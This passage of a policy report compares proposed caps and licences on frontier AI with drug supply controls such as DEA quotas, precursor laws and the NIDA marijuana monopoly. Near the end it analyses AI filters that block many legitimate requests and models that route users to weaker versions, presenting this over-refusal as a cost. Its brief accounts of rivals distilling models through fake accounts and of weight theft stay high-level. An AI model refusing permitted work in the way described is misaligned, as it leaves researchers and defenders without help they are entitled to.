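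Let C be a cap on training compute, set at the amount that today's best models need. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for the same ability falls each year. After t years, a developer needs only

C / gᵗ

A developer that can afford a smaller amount, D, therefore reaches today's frontier after

t = log(C/D) / log(g)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives Anson Ho's best guess that g is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If the cap C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known run, the smaller developer's compute D is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and g is 10, then the smaller developer catches up with today's frontier in two years, using a hundredth of the compute the cap allows.

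| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Developer with 1/10 of C | Developer with 1/100 of C | Developer with 1/1,000 of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

The evidence for any particular value is poor. The estimates Ho collected run from about 1.1 to 300, and none fully captures improvements in the later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 specifically for developers who are catching up.

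There is also good reason to think small developers gain less than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, on which modern language models are based, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 compared with an older design in a small run, and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. If many improvements work like this, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also lower g. Ho calculates that the study's results imply a g of about 2.2, which would stretch the two years in the example to nearly six.

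Falling chip prices, however, shorten the time needed to catch up. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). With g at 10, a developer whose budget stayed the same would catch up in about 20 months instead of 24.

To keep today's best abilities out of reach, the regulator would have to divide the cap every year by g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Under a fixed cap, licensed developers' models would still improve. After two years at g = 10, a run of the same size would achieve what takes 100 times as much compute today. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into better training methods for this reason. If g were 10 instead of the 3 its drafters cited, a model at the treaty's upper limit could be trained without monitoring after two years instead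 of four.

### Do compute thresholds still track danger?

GPT-5 is the clearest example of how training compute can mislead a regulator about capability. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A regulator that ranked the two by training compute would have put the weaker model first. OpenAI had put more effort into teaching a smaller model to reason through problems before answering. By Epoch's rough figures, such methods could let a model that cost $20 million in basic training match one that cost $200 million.

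Reasoning also moves some of the computing from training to use. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. None of the American, European and British thresholds Ansari reviewed counts the compute used to run a model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, creates another gap. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 percent on the MATH test, and a much smaller model distilled from it scored 92.8 percent. On the harder AIME test, they scored 79.8 and 55.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, though by less than ten times. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which is worrying if that skill is hacking.

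Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in competition at the frontier, and doubts that developers with a tenth as much can fully make up for it with distillation and copied methods. But between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on Epoch's general index. In October, the gap in cyber abilities was six to seven months, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks.

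A compute threshold is therefore more useful for identifying the next leading model than for identifying every dangerous one. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Barnett wants it to fall as training becomes more efficient, so that equally dangerous models remain prohibited. Each is right for his own purpose, but a single threshold can't serve both. A regulator that followed Belfield would keep its list of covered systems short, but it would stop examining last year's most dangerous abilities just as many more developers acquired them.

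LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute thresholds as one of the best available ways to pick out models for further scrutiny. The evidence supports that modest role. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against letting compute alone decide whether a risk is acceptable, as a hard cap would. Supporters of a cap therefore have to argue that better tests don't exist yet or would come too late.

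### Chips are easier to watch than coca

Supporters of compute limits can reply that AI hardware is much easier to police than a plant. A farmer can start a coca field on a hillside with some seedlings, but very few factories can make advanced AI chips. Belfield finds only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. New chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a secret rival is unlikely to appear soon.

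Large data centres are also hard to hide. The biggest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a regulator should have plenty of warning before anyone attempts a record-breaking training run.

The reply is strong for the first developer to reach a new level of ability but weaker for later ones. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is generous for an H100, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 64,000 chips for 90 days. With g at 10, the same ability would take about 640 chips after two years and 64 after three. Many organisations could have that many. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

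Tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those that companies have already sold. It would also soon cover most of the supply, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a register started today would cover about 60 percent of all the AI computing power sold to date after one year, and 84 percent after two. Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share, because a small fraction of a large stock could still be enough to train a dangerous model.

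## Does controlling the legal supply stop supply from elsewhere?

The US quota allows companies to make about 60 kilograms of cocaine in 2026. *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (Murphy, 2026) reports a UN estimate that illicit producers made roughly 4,100 metric tons in 2024, the latest year on record. At that rate, they make the entire US quota about every eight minutes.

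Illicit cocaine output has quadrupled in a decade, and the drug has become purer and cheaper. *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), from the UN information office UNRIC, attributes the growth to more coca fields and higher productivity. Illegal producers don't need leaf from Stepan, so their supply can grow even when, as the INCB found, almost nothing is diverted from the licensed channel.

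Controls on legal makers matter much more when traffickers depend on those makers, as they did for amphetamines in the 1960s.

### Amphetamines in the early 1970s

Witnesses at Senate hearings in 1969 estimated that half of the amphetamine legally made in the United States was diverted, according to a history by DEA (2026). GAO's *Efforts to Prevent Dangerous Drugs from Illicitly Reaching the Public*, a 1972 report by Congress's auditors, gives an official estimate that 90 percent of the "dangerous drugs" on the illicit market had come from licensed sources. That category included amphetamines and barbiturates.

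The government then cut the legal supply. Time's *Medicine* (1973) reported that the government had restricted amphetamine production in 1972, proposed sharper cuts for 1973, and recalled most diet drugs containing amphetamines.

The sources of illicit drugs changed. A later GAO report said that illicit laboratories and smugglers supplied about 75 percent of the dangerous drugs on the illegal market. But we can't tell from this share whether the market shrank. Suppose it had started with 90 diverted pills for every 10 from elsewhere. The outside share would reach 75 percent if diversion fell to about 3 pills and outside supply stayed at 10, which would be a success for the quotas. It would also reach 75 percent if diversion stayed at 90 and outside supply grew to 270, which would be a failure. GAO mentioned that illicitly made drugs had become more available, so they probably replaced at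 least some of the diverted ones.

Prices help explain why. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, notes that before 1965 illicit "speed labs" had to compete with diverted tablets that cost as little as 75 cents per thousand wholesale. The labs could hardly undercut that price, so anything that made diverted tablets scarce helped them. According to Brecher, some of the tablets were legal stimulants that American companies had exported to Mexico and smugglers had brought back.

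DEA's own early research was more encouraging. Gropper (1975), in *Evaluating Drug Control Effectiveness*, studied nine other drugs that the government put under new or tighter control in 1973. He compared reports of abuse from hospitals, crisis centres and medical examiners over the eight to ten months before and after each change. Reports per facility fell by 14 to 68 percent for all nine drugs, while reports for drugs whose status had not changed fell by only 1 to 9 percent.

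Quotas can't explain all of this. Five of the nine drugs were appetite suppressants in Schedules III and IV, which have no production quotas, and one of those five had the steepest fall. Prescription rules and the warning that comes with a new schedule may explain much of the decline. The follow-up was too short to show whether illicit makers later replaced the lost supply.

After independence in 1947, India set out to end non-medical poppy growing within ten years. *Effects of legal restraint on the use of drugs*, a 1976 review, reports that the government licensed each remaining grower, reduced their number by 60 percent and paid them not to sell on the illicit market. The number of registered opium addicts fell from 432,609 in 1958 to 121,178 in 1964. Licensing was not the only cause of this drop, since India also stepped up its efforts against trafficking and some addicts may have stopped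 registering.

None of these cases involved a sole maker. They suggest that tightening legal production can reduce diversion when diversion is the main problem, but they are poor evidence about how much total use falls.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The best evidence on closing a small number of suppliers comes from methamphetamine, which illicit laboratories made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both used in ordinary medicines. A 1988 law regulated bulk ephedrine powder but exempted tablets. According to DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, investigators found ephedrine tablets at an illicit laboratory within a month. Congress extended the controls to most ephedrine tablets in 1993 but left out pseudoephedrine tablets.

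Then, between May and December 1995, DEA seized more than 25 metric tons of the two chemicals from three companies that were supplying the illicit trade. One manufacturer's records showed purchases of about 191 metric tons in 17 months.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

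The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

According to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, the study compared California data from before and after the crackdown. The changes were so large and sudden that the initial drop is unlikely to be a coincidence. The recovery is harder to interpret because other things in the drug market could have changed over eighteen months.

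The closures also show how a government can benefit when only a few companies supply a product. If 300 small companies had been selling the chemicals, closing three would have done little. But DEA closed off these suppliers abruptly. A quota on a sole maker usually changes once a year after public notice, which gives traffickers time to look for another source.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Because the laws started on different dates, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare changes in states that had acted with changes in states that had not yet done so. The 1995 study had no such comparison group.

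The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but the purity-adjusted price did not rise, and positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not fall significantly. The laws affected small laboratories most, and DEA evidence suggested that imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. The laws still made some communities safer, since the laboratories produced toxic waste, but people who wanted the drug could get it from elsewhere.

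Researchers disagree about how well such controls work. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied laws that required a prescription for these medicines and also found fewer small laboratories but no effect on prices. Giommoni, in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve studies by a team under a different Cunningham, James K., that linked controls on drug-making chemicals to lower purity and fewer people needing treatment. Controls on large suppliers seem to have a larger effect than controls on shoppers, at least for a while.

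A national AI licence would be in much the same position as one of those state laws. It could reduce the number of dangerous models that companies build in the country without reducing the number that people there can use.

### OxyContin and heroin

The 2010 change to OxyContin comes closer to a restriction on one maker. That August, Purdue Pharma replaced its long-acting oxycodone tablet with one that was much harder to crush for snorting or injecting. Because one company made the tablet, the change reached the whole country at roughly the same time.

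*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the tablet was reformulated. The rise was faster where people already had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. The paper estimates that the new tablet prevented some deaths from prescription opioids, but that an equal number of heroin deaths replaced them.

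*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common. A general rise in heroin trafficking would not obviously produce that pattern, although other differences between the states could explain part of it.

These studies show that restricting one product can fail, or even backfire, when users are already dependent and a more dangerous substitute is easy to find. They don't measure what a quota would do, because Purdue changed the form of the drug, not the amount. A quota would also have reduced the supply for patients who took the tablets as prescribed.

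People who commented on DEA's 2026 quotas had the same fear, that patients in pain would turn to illicit fentanyl. DEA replied that its quotas covered legitimate medical need and that patients should use only registered pharmacies. Its reply included no estimate of how many patients might switch.

An AI customer can make a similar switch. If OpenAI refuses to help a security tester, the tester can download an open-weight model and run it privately. OpenAI then loses the records and filters that would have revealed whether the tester was honest.

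### When outside supply does not fill the gap

When one source of a drug is cut off, others don't always replace it quickly. Afghanistan was the world's main source of opium until the Taliban banned the crop, and its production fell by 95 percent in 2023. Chloé Carpentier, who heads a research section at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, told a UN meeting that other countries had since grown a little more, but not nearly enough to compensate (United Nations, 2026). Old Afghan stocks have partly made up for the lost production. She expected them to last until the end of 2026, with a major shortage in 2027.

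The Taliban could do this because they governed the land where most of the world's illicit opium grew. The DEA has no such power over coca fields in South America. The Afghan ban may still not reduce harm in the long run. Carpentier worried most that synthetic opioids, some more potent than fentanyl, would replace heroin.

### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the most important outside supply for an American AI licence. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. The committees' chairmen used the language of drugs in the press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

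The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that American companies in general were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

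These are ordinary, lawful customers. An American hospital can't turn to a trafficker for cocaine because Stepan's is too expensive, but DoorDash can legally download a Chinese model if American ones cost too much. An American licence that made domestic models more expensive or delayed their release could therefore push lawful business towards models that no American regulator had examined.

Congress could also ban the foreign models, but the ban would be hard to enforce. The committees point out that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without revealing its origin. The committees also want the United States to develop its own alternative to the Chinese open-weight models. That would be difficult if a licence discouraged American developers from publishing weights.

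### How long is the lead?

On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. In October, Epoch estimated the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. According to the House report, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview only five months earlier because of those abilities.

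In June, Anthropic had predicted that many companies would have similar models in six to twelve months. One company, Zhipu, had one in about three months, even though the Commerce Department restricts exports to it.

The comparison covers only one kind of task, and American developers have a commercial interest in making Chinese models look threatening. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, gave the comparison some independent support by calling Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but that doesn't show the model equals Mythos Preview. Even if Epoch's longer estimate is more accurate, the lead is a matter of months.

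Attackers may not need to wait for the gap to close, because a model behind the frontier can still do serious damage to an organisation with weak defences. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

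The foreign supply may not last. The committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state support, and that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also say that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, the gap between closed models and ones that anybody can download might widen, but the models already in circulation would remain available.

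### Copied answers

A rival can catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on an American model's answers. The House committees say federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this through fake accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. The committees believe much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

An American company sells its AI model's answers abroad, a rival uses them to build its own model, and American companies then download that model because it is cheaper. This resembles the path of the stimulants that went to Mexico and back.

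Access licences could make this harder. A rival needs many answers from the model, so identity checks and limits on unusual use would raise its costs. Reports of suspicious orders are supposed to work in a similar way, by exposing a pharmacy that buys too much oxycodone. But the controls would have to cover ordinary versions of the model as well as restricted ones. The filters on the public Fable 5 blocked some risky hacking requests, but a rival could still have learned a lot from its answers about programming.

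It is hard to know how much Zhipu gained this way. Closing the accounts could lengthen the American lead considerably if copying was the main reason for Zhipu's progress, but an access licence would make little difference if Zhipu mostly relied on its own research and chips. The House committees' view fits the copying explanation. However, Epoch estimates that distillation reduces the computing needed for broad abilities by less than a factor of ten, which suggests that a rival still has to do a good deal of the work itself.

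### Stolen weights

Stealing a model is faster still, since a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the stolen model takes few chips, so even a government that controls the large data centres may not be able to stop its use.

Belfield describes RAND's five-level security scale. In 2024, no AI company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Stopping the most capable governments requires the fifth level, and he suggests that companies may need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach it.

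One careless or dishonest recipient can defeat restrictions on who receives the weights. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In the DEA's terms, this was diversion by a registered handler, but a single leak was enough to supply everyone who wanted a copy.

A sole developer would give the government fewer buildings to guard, but it would also give foreign spies an obvious target. Since spies would need to succeed only once, the monopoly would have to be much more secure than any of the companies it replaced.

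### Smuggled chips

Chips are the part of AI most like contraband, because they have to be carried across a border. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

That is more than twice the roughly 64,000 chips that could match the largest known training run in 90 days. Smugglers still might not be able to supply such a run, because the chips may have gone to many buyers, and a developer needs most of them in one place with fast connections between them. But smaller groups would be enough to run a stolen model, or to copy a frontier ability a year or two later.

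Chips also last for years, so a smuggled chip can train one model after another, whereas a trafficker has to replace each shipment of cocaine after selling or losing it. Even if customs officers stopped half of the smuggled chips each year, the total that had got through would still grow.

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and entering it in a register. Inspectors would follow chips from one owner to the next and make surprise checks. They would also compare each data centre's reports of its computing with the chips on site. The closest equivalent in drug control is the record that buyers and sellers of oxycodone must keep. The register would have the same weakness as that record, because it would cover only chips that entered the system legally.

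### Where AI is easier to control than coca, and where it is harder

| | Cocaine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider needs to start | Land, coca plants and chemicals | Tens of thousands of advanced chips, or somebody else's weights |
| What it needs to keep supplying users | More leaf every season | Chips to run the model, but no more training |
| How the product crosses a border | In loads that police can seize | As a file |
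| What a seizure removes | The whole load | One copy |

AI chips are more like ephedrine than coca because so few factories can make them. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg explain that governments had some hope of controlling ephedrine because making it requires a complex industrial process. Chips are even harder to make, so the effects of a successful restriction might last longer than the four months it took methamphetamine prices to recover.

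The advantage disappears once an outsider has a model. Cocaine traffickers have to grow, refine and smuggle every kilogram, and each trip gives the police another chance to stop them, whereas the developer of an open-weight model only has to publish it once. Stopping 90 percent of cocaine shipments would be an extraordinary achievement, but stopping 90 percent of attempts to publish a dangerous model would achieve very little, because one release is enough to make it widely available.

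A published model becomes less useful for some purposes as it ages. Attackers can use a hacking model against fewer victims as companies repair the flaws it can exploit, so they need newer models to keep up. But instructions for making a biological weapon are just as dangerous after ten years, unless governments have improved their other defences.

### What a few months are worth

The 1995 methamphetamine shortage did some good even though it was temporary. Hospital admissions stayed below their old level long after the price had recovered, and people who avoided an overdose or addiction in that time benefited.

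A delay in AI could be worth more, because defenders can make permanent improvements while it lasts. When a hospital repairs a software flaw, the flaw stays repaired even after criminals get a better model. At the early pace of Project Glasswing's partners, a five-month lead would let defenders find roughly 25,000 serious flaws, though finding them helps only if someone repairs them in time.

A simple calculation shows how long a restriction is worth keeping. Suppose an American developer reaches a dangerous ability first, and the government keeps it from the public for d months. The best outsider needs L months to publish a model with the same ability. The ability becomes freely available after

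min(d, L)

months, meaning whichever of the two is shorter. If L is 5 and the government chooses 12, people everywhere can get the ability after five months. For the other seven, the rule mainly restricts Americans who obey it.

Policy can change L. Better security, checks on suspicious accounts, and keeping chips away from rivals would lengthen it. A ban on American open-weight models would lengthen it only if foreign developers had been depending on those models or if American developers would otherwise have been the first to publish.

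Five extra months won't make a biological attack less likely unless governments use them for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### When a national licence needs foreign agreement

The United States can give its hospitals and software companies a head start without asking any other country. It can also require American developers to guard their weights and test their models. These rules reduce risks from American companies even if foreign companies ignore them.

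The United States would need foreign agreement if the licence is meant to keep an ability from everyone for longer than the American lead lasts. Scher and colleagues expected a pause by the United States alone to last six months, which is close to its current lead in cyber abilities. A longer pause would need cooperation from China, and from any other country that had enough chips to take over the work or let Chinese companies use its chips.

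Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. He models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The threat of losing imports would work well on countries that depend on them. It would work less well on countries that can make their own chips, and those might be the ones the United States most needs to influence.

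Drug control shows that a treaty alone is not enough to stop illicit supply. Almost every country has joined the Single Convention, but illicit cocaine production still quadrupled because governments that had promised to suppress coca couldn't control the places where it grew. A government that wanted to stop a large training run inside its borders could do so more easily, by cutting off the data centre's electricity. It would be harder to deal with a government that secretly wanted the run to continue, or one that kept its promise about training but let its companies publish the models they already had.

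## What restricted supply costs legitimate users

From 1968 to 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only place in the United States with federal permission to grow marijuana for research. It grew the crop under contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), which decided which scientists could have it. Unlike in the small coca trade, other growers wanted to compete, but DEA kept them out. Mississippi is therefore the closest American test of what happens when the government insists on one supplier.

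### One grower for every researcher

NIDA's marijuana was weak. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues, 2017) compared NIDA's varieties with 2,980 samples from four cities where state law allowed sales. THC, the compound that makes people high, averaged about 5 percent in NIDA's plants and 19 percent in the Seattle samples. NIDA's plants also had 11 to 23 times as much cannabinol, which forms as THC breaks down. As of 2016, NIDA offered no edibles or concentrates, although customers in Colorado were buying about 650,000 edible products a month.

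Marijuana sampled in cities had nearly four times as much THC as NIDA's, so a scientist who used NIDA's to study driving could underestimate the effect of what people were actually smoking. Two laboratories made the measurements and the city samples weren't random, but those problems probably can't explain such a large difference. The University of Mississippi also didn't tell scientists which variety it had sent them, according to *Comparative Genetic Structure of Cannabis sativa*, and that would make an experiment harder to repeat.

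Lyle Craker, the University of Massachusetts professor whose application DEA turned down, first applied in 2001. A non-profit group that hoped to develop marijuana into a prescription medicine was going to pay his costs. In February 2007, after nine days of hearings, DEA's administrative law judge recommended approval. According to the First Circuit's *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2013), the judge found the supply of marijuana inadequate because NIDA had refused some researchers who already had DEA registrations and approval from federal health officials. The judge also found that researchers NIDA approved had been able to get marijuana of good enough quality.

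DEA rejected the recommendation in January 2009. It said NIDA had refused those researchers because their proposals lacked scientific merit, not because it had run out of marijuana. NIDA also supplied marijuana free or at cost, so a new grower was unlikely to lower the price. DEA then required Craker to show both that his safeguards were good and that existing supply and competition were inadequate. DEA had opposed much the same test when Noramco wanted it applied to opium importers, and it admitted that it had read the law inconsistently. The First Circuit denied Craker's petition in 2013.

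DEA had a good point about price, but the judge's point about access was stronger, because ample supply doesn't help a scientist whom the only supplier refuses. NIDA may have been right about the merit of each proposal, but scientists it refused could have applied to a second grower if there had been one.

In 2016 DEA announced that it would register more marijuana growers, but for years it neither approved nor refused any application under the new policy, according to the First Circuit's *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2022). The applicants didn't know that government lawyers were reviewing the policy. In June 2018 the lawyers concluded, in an unpublished opinion, that the Single Convention required DEA to buy each grower's entire crop and control the wholesale trade. The Justice Department published the opinion in April 2020, after one of the applicants, the Scottsdale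 Research Institute, sued.

DEA issued new rules that December. In May 2021, DEA (2021) announced that it had sent agreements to several growers as the next step towards approval. It registered Scottsdale that autumn, but Craker was still waiting in August 2022, 21 years after he first applied.

Scientists soon had more choice. *DEA-Approved Bulk Cannabis Suppliers*, from the NCCIH branch of the National Institutes of Health, lists seven as of March 2023, including Mississippi. One would grow varieties to order, and another offered extracts with up to 85 percent THC. These are the companies' own descriptions, but the products described include much of what researchers had been missing. The new rules still give DEA a monopoly on much of the wholesale trade. That should do less harm than a monopoly on growing, because the growers can compete on quality.

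The Justice Department (2026) loosened the controls further in April by moving FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III. It said the change would allow more research into whether they are safe and effective.

### Do quotas cause drug shortages?

GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015) counted 168 shortages of controlled drugs between January 2001 and June 2013. They lasted nearly a year on average. Some ambulance crews gave patients less pain relief to make their supplies last, and hospitals postponed operations. Some parents called more than 30 pharmacies to find ADHD medicine for a child. During a morphine shortage, patients died because staff converted pain reliever doses incorrectly.

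In 2011 and 2012, DEA set manufacturers' annual quotas about 180 days after the deadline in its own regulations, which left the companies almost no time before the new year began. When a manufacturer asked for more during the year, DEA took 58 days on average to answer. The agency said it didn't have enough staff. It received more than 3,000 applications in 2012, or about 375 for each of the eight scientists it hoped to have after its next round of hiring.

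It is harder to show that the delays caused shortages. Manufacturers blamed quotas for only 7 of the 40 Schedule II shortages in FDA's data for January 2010 to June 2013. GAO couldn't confirm that late quotas had caused or worsened any shortage. DEA objected in a letter to GAO that the report's title was inconsistent with that finding.

Another of GAO's figures supports DEA's position. Drugs in Schedules III and IV have no production quotas, but their shortages lasted about as long as those of Schedule II drugs, averaging 356 to 359 days. If quotas were the main obstacle to ending a shortage, the Schedule II shortages should have lasted longer. The comparison is rough because the schedules contain different medicines, and it can't show whether quotas make shortages more frequent.

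DEA overstated its case, though, when it told GAO that quotas can't cause shortages because manufacturers decide which products to make with their quotas. A manufacturer that has used up its quota can't make any of those products. In its order for 2026, DEA says it has granted some manufacturers quotas for particular dosage forms to avert shortages, which it would have no reason to do if quotas had no effect on them.

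### When quota runs out at one company and goes unused at another

A country can have unused quota and a shortage caused by quotas at the same time. Let q be a company's quota and k the amount it is able to make. With two companies, total output is

min(q₁, k₁) + min(q₂, k₂)

Suppose the national quota is 100, with 80 assigned to one company and 20 to another. A fire cuts the first company's capacity to 30. The second could make 60 but is allowed to make only 20, so together they produce 50, half the national quota. Raising the national quota wouldn't help unless DEA gave the increase to the second company.

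Something similar happened in 2018, when hospitals ran short of injectable opioids. Pfizer held much of the quota for these products and was having manufacturing problems, so DEA moved some of Pfizer's quota to other companies. Reallocating quota is the right remedy in principle, but it works only if the other companies have spare equipment for making sterile injections.

Stimulants for ADHD became scarce in 2022. FDA and DEA said that manufacturers had left some of their amphetamine quota unused, which is good evidence that the national total was high enough. But the total doesn't show whether one company used up its quota while another had plenty left.

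Many patients who commented on the 2026 quotas had been to several pharmacies to fill a single prescription. Some said that people in untreated pain had killed themselves. DEA replied that shortages can result from manufacturing problems, processing delays and supply chain disruptions, and that FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Anson points out that the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists had listed both drugs as in shortage since 2023. FDA relies on reports from manufacturers, while the society also surveys pharmacies, so its list is probably closer to what patients experience.

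Some patients also go without because wholesalers limit how much pharmacies can order. Commenters said that since the national opioid settlements, wholesalers had increasingly capped orders and treated any increase as suspicious, so pharmacies hesitated to order more for fear of being cut off. DEA correctly answered that its quotas don't set these limits. But wholesalers are much more likely to be sued for shipping too many opioids than too few, so they have a reason to set limits below what patients need.

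### Who goes without in AI?

AI companies have a similar reason to refuse too many requests. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, and the model returned with tighter safeguards that switch users to weaker models more often. Londoño doesn't estimate how many legitimate requests this affects.

Even an accurate filter could block many legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter blocks 90 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If the company tightened the filter, those rates might rise to 95 percent and 3 percent. The filter would then block five more malicious requests and about 20,000 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile if each malicious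 request could help someone start an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome were a vandalised website.

Security teams find flaws later when they have to wait for a model. Project Glasswing's partners each found roughly 100 serious flaws per month early on. At that pace, an organisation that had to wait out the 13-day restriction on GPT-5.6 would have found about 43 serious flaws later than it could have. The figure for a typical organisation is probably much lower, because Anthropic chose partners with unusually important software, and other organisations could use older models while they waited. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, and only about 200 had become partners by early June. If each of the others missed one serious flaw, the total would be far larger than the number the first partners found.

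Restricted supply can leave biologists with worse tools as well as delays. Questions about designing a vaccine may resemble questions about designing a weapon, and the public version of Fable may pass them to an older model. The biologist can continue with that weaker model, as marijuana researchers did with NIDA's inferior plants.

Outside safety researchers study the model itself, so if they can test only the public version, with its filters on, they may learn little about the version that approved customers use. Marijuana researchers had the same problem when they studied plants much weaker than the ones people were buying. Safety researchers could study an open-weight model instead, but this wouldn't reveal faults specific to the closed one.

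An AI developer also has more reason than NIDA did to refuse a researcher whose findings might reflect badly on its product. NIDA made no profit from its marijuana, but an AI company could lose customers over a bad result.

### Three causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example from drugs | Possible counterpart in AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | NIDA refuses a scientist who has the other federal approvals | The only developer refuses a safety researcher | Another supplier, or an independent body to decide who gets access |
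| A cap | A manufacturer with idle machines has used up its quota | A developer has spare chips but no permission to use them | A higher cap, or a transfer of unused permission |
| Slow administration | Quotas arrive as the year begins | Defenders get approval after attackers have a similar model | More staff, deadlines, and temporary permission during a delay |

A remedy for one cause of restricted supply may do nothing about another. If DEA had raised the marijuana quota in 2007, NIDA could still have refused to supply the same scientists. Registering ten more manufacturers of a drug won't increase its supply if the national quota is already fully used.

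The AI examples from 2026 involve limits on who gets access and delays, since the United States doesn't cap the training or use of AI. A cap could harm users more than a delay, because nobody, however trustworthy, can use a model that no one is allowed to train.

#### Second sources

GAO examined 87 shortages that pharmacists considered critical. Only one company made the drug in 39 of them, and five or more companies made it in 8. This suggests that relying on a sole supplier is risky, but estimating how risky would also require knowing what share of all controlled drugs have a single maker.

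AI customers currently have several suppliers, so a security team that OpenAI turns down can apply to Anthropic. Under MAGIC, it would have no other source of the most advanced models. A second supplier is less useful if both have to follow the same government instruction. For example, a second opium processor would help buyers less if DEA were late in setting both processors' quotas.

#### Reserves

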